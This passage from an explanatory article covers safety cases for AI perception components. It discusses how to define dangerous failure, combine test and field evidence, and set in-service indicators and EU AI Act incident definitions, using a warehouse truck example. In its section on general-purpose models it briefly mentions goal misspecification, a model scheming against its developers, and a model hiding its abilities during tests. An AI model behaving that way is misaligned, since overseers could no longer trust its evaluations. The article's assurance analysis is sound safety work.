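A definition can also influence training. In earlier work on sepsis treatment, the York researchers classed a sudden change in vasopressor dose as hazardous, with a threshold of 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A model trained by reinforcement learning recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers added a penalty for large changes and revised the inputs, the figure fell to 8%. Habli and colleagues describe this as much closer to what clinicians do,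 but it is still 170 cases, compared with 60 for clinicians. A safety case would have to explain why the difference is acceptable or what prevents those doses from reaching patients.

### Splitting a numerical target between testing and operation

Neither structure gives a formula for combining test results with what happens in service. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany provide one in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). Their formula supports one branch of a safety case, the claim that a component meets a numerical target. A second branch argues that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

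One example is a component that detects stop signs on German public roads. A safety-related failure occurs if an image contains a stop sign and the model finds none. The failure is a safety violation only if the component doesn't signal to the rest of the system that its output may be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that violations occur in at most 0.2% of images that contain a stop sign.

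The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the highest failure rate consistent with the test results.
- *o* is the chance that the component is working outside its intended scope, for instance in France.
- *d* is the share of failures inside the scope that a runtime monitor catches.
- *e* is the share of out-of-scope uses that another check catches.

The argument succeeds if the following is no higher than the target:

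chance of a violation ≤ *p* × (1 − *o*) × (1 − *d*) + *o* × (1 − *e*)

The first part covers failures inside the scope that the monitor doesn't catch. The second assumes that the component always fails outside the scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything it was never meant to see. (The paper writes the first part as *p* × (1 − *o* − *d*), which is slightly too low, but the difference doesn't affect the rounded results.)

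Kläs and colleagues also allow for incorrect labels. They assume that each incorrect label could hide a safety-related failure, so if 0.1% of test images have the wrong label, they add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate found in testing.

| What the argument takes into account | Highest *p* allowed with perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
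| Also, 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also, a monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also, a location check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

These figures are upper limits on the true rate, so the rate measured in the test has to be lower. With 100,000 images, testing alone requires fewer than 149 misses if the labels are perfect, and fewer than 64 with the label errors. A team that ignored wrong labels could accept a model with more than twice the allowable number of misses.

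The monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but with so small a sample, developers can claim a detection rate of only about 30% at the required confidence. The location check uses satellite positioning to tell when the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving outside Germany accounts for half of out-of-scope use and that the check catches 99% of it. They also advise developers to install more general detectors of unfamiliar images, but question giving these any numerical credit because no data set represents everything outside the scope.

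The same arithmetic applies to the truck. Suppose the camera may breach its statement on 1% of all demands, including those outside the conditions, when a door is open or the floor is wet. If no demands fell outside the conditions, 299 staged demands without a breach would be enough. If 0.2% do, the number rises to 373. A door switch that stops the truck in 90% of those cases would reduce it to 304. If the people reviewing the recordings also wrongly mark a late report as on time in 0.3% of demands, it rises to 438. More careful reviewing may therefore cost less than more nights of testing.

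For this structure, the definition has to state where the scope ends, which wrong outputs count, and whether an error still counts if the component gives a warning. A warning helps only if the system can respond safely in the time left, so the truck's definition should count a miss that came with a warning as harmless only when the truck stops.

The unit of counting also matters. The stop-sign target applies to images, but the danger is that the car drives through the junction without stopping. Kläs and colleagues assume that someone has already derived the component's target from the system's, for instance with a fault tree. Without that step, the arithmetic can be correct but apply to the wrong event. The paper illustrates the structure with a worked example, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried it on real applications.

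### When the claim is about injuries and the evidence is about images

Suppose the top claim in a supplier's safety case is that the truck "will not seriously injure anyone during its service life". The claim below it is that "the perception system is sufficiently accurate", and the evidence is a test report in which the camera found people in 99.2% of 50,000 images. A reviewer could check the report, find it correct and approve the case.

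But the report gives almost no information about injuries, because it doesn't show how the misses cluster. If the misses are scattered, the camera may never breach its statement. If they all involve people it never recognises, it misses about 8 of the 1,000 people who step into the truck's path each year.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish a "measured claim", which states what a test found, from a "useful claim", which the argument needs. Some accepted theory has to connect the two. For the truck, the connection has four steps:

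1. Recordings of whole encounters convert missed images into breaches of the camera statement per demand.
2. Tests of the scanner and brakes convert breaches into dangerous failures of the truck.
3. A count of demands converts the rate per demand into a rate per year.
4. Impact speeds and injury data convert dangerous failures into expected injuries.

The definition is in the middle of this chain, so it is a convenient place to look for the break. If a safety case doesn't include the number of dangerous failures its evidence implies, the top claim and the test report are probably unrelated.

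Standards don't always prevent this. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 required claims of acceptable perception performance to include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. It left other measures to manufacturers, who could supply both rates per image and never calculate a rate per encounter.

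Researchers can also lose the link between a safety case and its definition of dangerous failure when they simplify. Dong and colleagues say that only safety-related misclassifications should count, such as a red traffic light labelled green, but their worked example also counts harmless ones, for brevity. That is reasonable when demonstrating a statistical method, but a real safety case that did the same would no longer measure the dangerous event.

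A reviewer can expose the break with a few questions:

- Which event does the top claim limit, and where is its written definition?
- Is the evidence per image, per encounter or per hour, and who converted it into the unit of the top claim?
- If the model's miss rate doubled tomorrow, how many more dangerous failures would occur each year?
- Could the model pass every test in the case and still miss the same person from first sight to impact?
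- Which other barriers does the calculation rely on, and has anyone tested them on the cases that the model gets wrong?
- Which output errors did the team consider and leave out, and why?
- Do the test conditions match the conditions in the top claim?
- What result would have made the team reject the system?

The question about doubling the miss rate is probably the quickest test. Anyone who has built the link can answer it in a minute, and others will usually talk about accuracy instead.

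### Criticism of AI assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades working on critical systems such as aircraft flight control, see three main ways AI assurance can go wrong. It may address the wrong risks, its techniques may be too weak for the risks it does address, or it may fail to communicate its claims to the public and others.

They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps: describe the environment, state what the system should do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, validate those requirements, specify how the system works, build and verify it, and argue the overall case. By their account, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They attribute all the failures to requirements that didn't deal with the hazards, sometimes because of mistakes in earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing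 737 MAX, whose requirements didn't address the danger from a single faulty sensor.

If that pattern carries over to AI, a poor definition of dangerous failure is a more serious weakness than a small test set. But it may not carry over completely, because aircraft software can be inspected line by line and a trained model is much harder to verify, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They think random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give very low confidence, and they recommend independent guards that check the model's behaviour. The truck's scanner is one such guard.

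They also want teams to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the scanner claim might be that the scanner can't detect a picker leaning out from the first shelf. The team has to refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This is useful because the people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed.

There is no strong evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that companies adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, which showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. A precise definition of dangerous failure makes that harder, because later events can contradict a safety case built on it.

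### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have started to write safety cases too, and researchers disagree about whether these cases define hazards well enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of this work for using the term "safety case" without the methods that go with it. They object to arguments that are written after a model is finished and conclude that it is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. They say an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

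Feakins and colleagues criticize how researchers define hazards. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Other researchers count a model's ability to help somebody make a weapon as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues raise the case of goal misspecification, where training gives a model a different goal from the one its developers intended. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone could have foreseen a certain number of deaths, or when the model is also scheming against its developers, and who decides.

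A damage threshold ranks outcomes by severity, but it doesn't identify the event that an engineer should prevent or count. Feakins and colleagues are right about this, although they offer only a basic example argument and don't supply the missing definitions. (Habli is also the first author of the BIG paper, so the two aren't independent.)

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety methods assume clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. But developers of general-purpose models discover capabilities after training, often have no correct answer to compare an output with, and may depend on a model that its supplier updates without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore propose safety arguments that developers keep revising, including arguments that a new system is no worse than the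 one it replaces.

These positions can be reconciled. A definition that applies "whatever the cause" doesn't require a list of failure modes, because it describes what must not happen to people. For example, a hospital that uses a supplier's language model to suggest drug doses can keep its definition when the supplier updates the model, but it has to repeat the tests and review its list of output errors. The definition does need a demand and a set of conditions, and a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has neither.

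Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers of general-purpose models work through representative applications in detail. A developer could write one definition for the hospital and another for a company that lets the model operate its computers. These would cover only part of the model's use, but they would give reviewers specific events to test. Some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests. Habli and colleagues recommend that developers show with high confidence that such behaviour doesn't occur, without labelling it safe or unsafe before they know the context.

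### Testing the claim in service

Once the trucks are running, events in the warehouse provide evidence for or against the safety case. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement that a team compares with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but that the claim can also be false when the threshold has not been crossed.

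Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as the number of unexpected activations of a backup, give earlier warning. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, and the truck example shows why. A truck that exactly meets its limit of one dangerous failure in five years still has an 18% chance of at least one in any given year, so a single failure is weak evidence that the truck exceeds its limit. Two in one year would be strong evidence, because the probability of that is below 2% if the truck meets the limit.

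Camera breaches are more informative. At the permitted rate of 1%, the team should see about 10 a year, nearly all of which end with the scanner stopping the truck. If the team sets the threshold at 16 breaches a year, a camera that just meets its requirement has about a 5% chance of reaching it through bad luck, while a camera whose breach rate had doubled would have about an 84% chance. That doubling would raise the expected number of dangerous failures only from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, an increase that might go unnoticed for a decade.

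With counts this small, crossing a threshold doesn't prove that a claim is false, even if the standard's definition implies that it does. The team should decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept. It also needs reports from pickers, because an automatic log doesn't record a person whom both sensors missed.

The indicators are meaningful only if someone classifies each event by the agreed definition. Two people can do this independently, using the recorded distances and times, before they learn whether anyone was hurt. Each entry should give the version of the definition used, the conditions, the cause and any barrier that worked.

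When an indicator crosses its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues list three kinds of response: change the safety case or its indicators, restrict operation, or change the system. The warehouse could lower the speed limit to 1 m/s the same day, close an aisle while engineers look for the cause, or take all the trucks out of service. Too many dangerous failures is a reason to fix the truck, not to reword the definition. The team should revise the definition when:

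- the truck injures somebody in an event that the definition doesn't count
- events keep happening outside the stated conditions
- the two people classifying events disagree on more than, say, one in ten
- the context record changes, for example because the site buys faster trucks
- the definition counts events that nobody, including the pickers, considers dangerous

The indicators need checking as well. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", one of which records any loss that occurs when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If a truck hit a picker after a year of normal readings, the team would know that it had been measuring the wrong things. Ratiu and colleagues' proposal is early, and they list many ways it could fail, including warnings that arrive too late to act on.

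### Legal definitions in the EU AI Act

A company in Europe may also have to classify the same components and events under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The truck's camera component fits the first part of the definition if the truck relies on it to brake. If the scanner alone performs the safety function, the camera may still fit the second part, for instance if a false alarm could stop the truck on the ramp.

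The Act doesn't say whether "failure or malfunction" includes a detector that works as built but misses somebody. A cautious team would assume it does. An AI system isn't automatically high-risk because it is a safety component. Its classification also depends on the type of product or use and on other conditions in the Act.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The truck's definition is based on what the truck failed to do rather than on the outcome, so an event often meets only one of the two definitions.

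| Event | Dangerous failure of the truck? | Serious incident under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera reports a picker late, and the truck stops 20 cm short | Yes | No, nobody was hurt |
| The camera and scanner miss a picker, and the truck breaks his leg | Yes | Probably |
| A picker steps out 2 m ahead, and the truck brakes promptly but breaks his leg | No | Possibly, depending on whether the AI system contributed |
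| The camera reports a picker in time, but the brakes fail and the truck breaks his leg | Yes | Depends on whether the "AI system" is the camera component or the whole truck |

The log needs separate entries for dangerous failures and serious incidents. A company that recorded only serious incidents would discard most of its early warnings, while recording only dangerous failures might lead it to overlook an injury that it has to report. Providers of high-risk systems normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died, so they have little time to debate definitions after an incident.

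According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably follow the same dates. Because the amending law changed the Act, a company should check both definitions in the consolidated text before copying them into a safety case.
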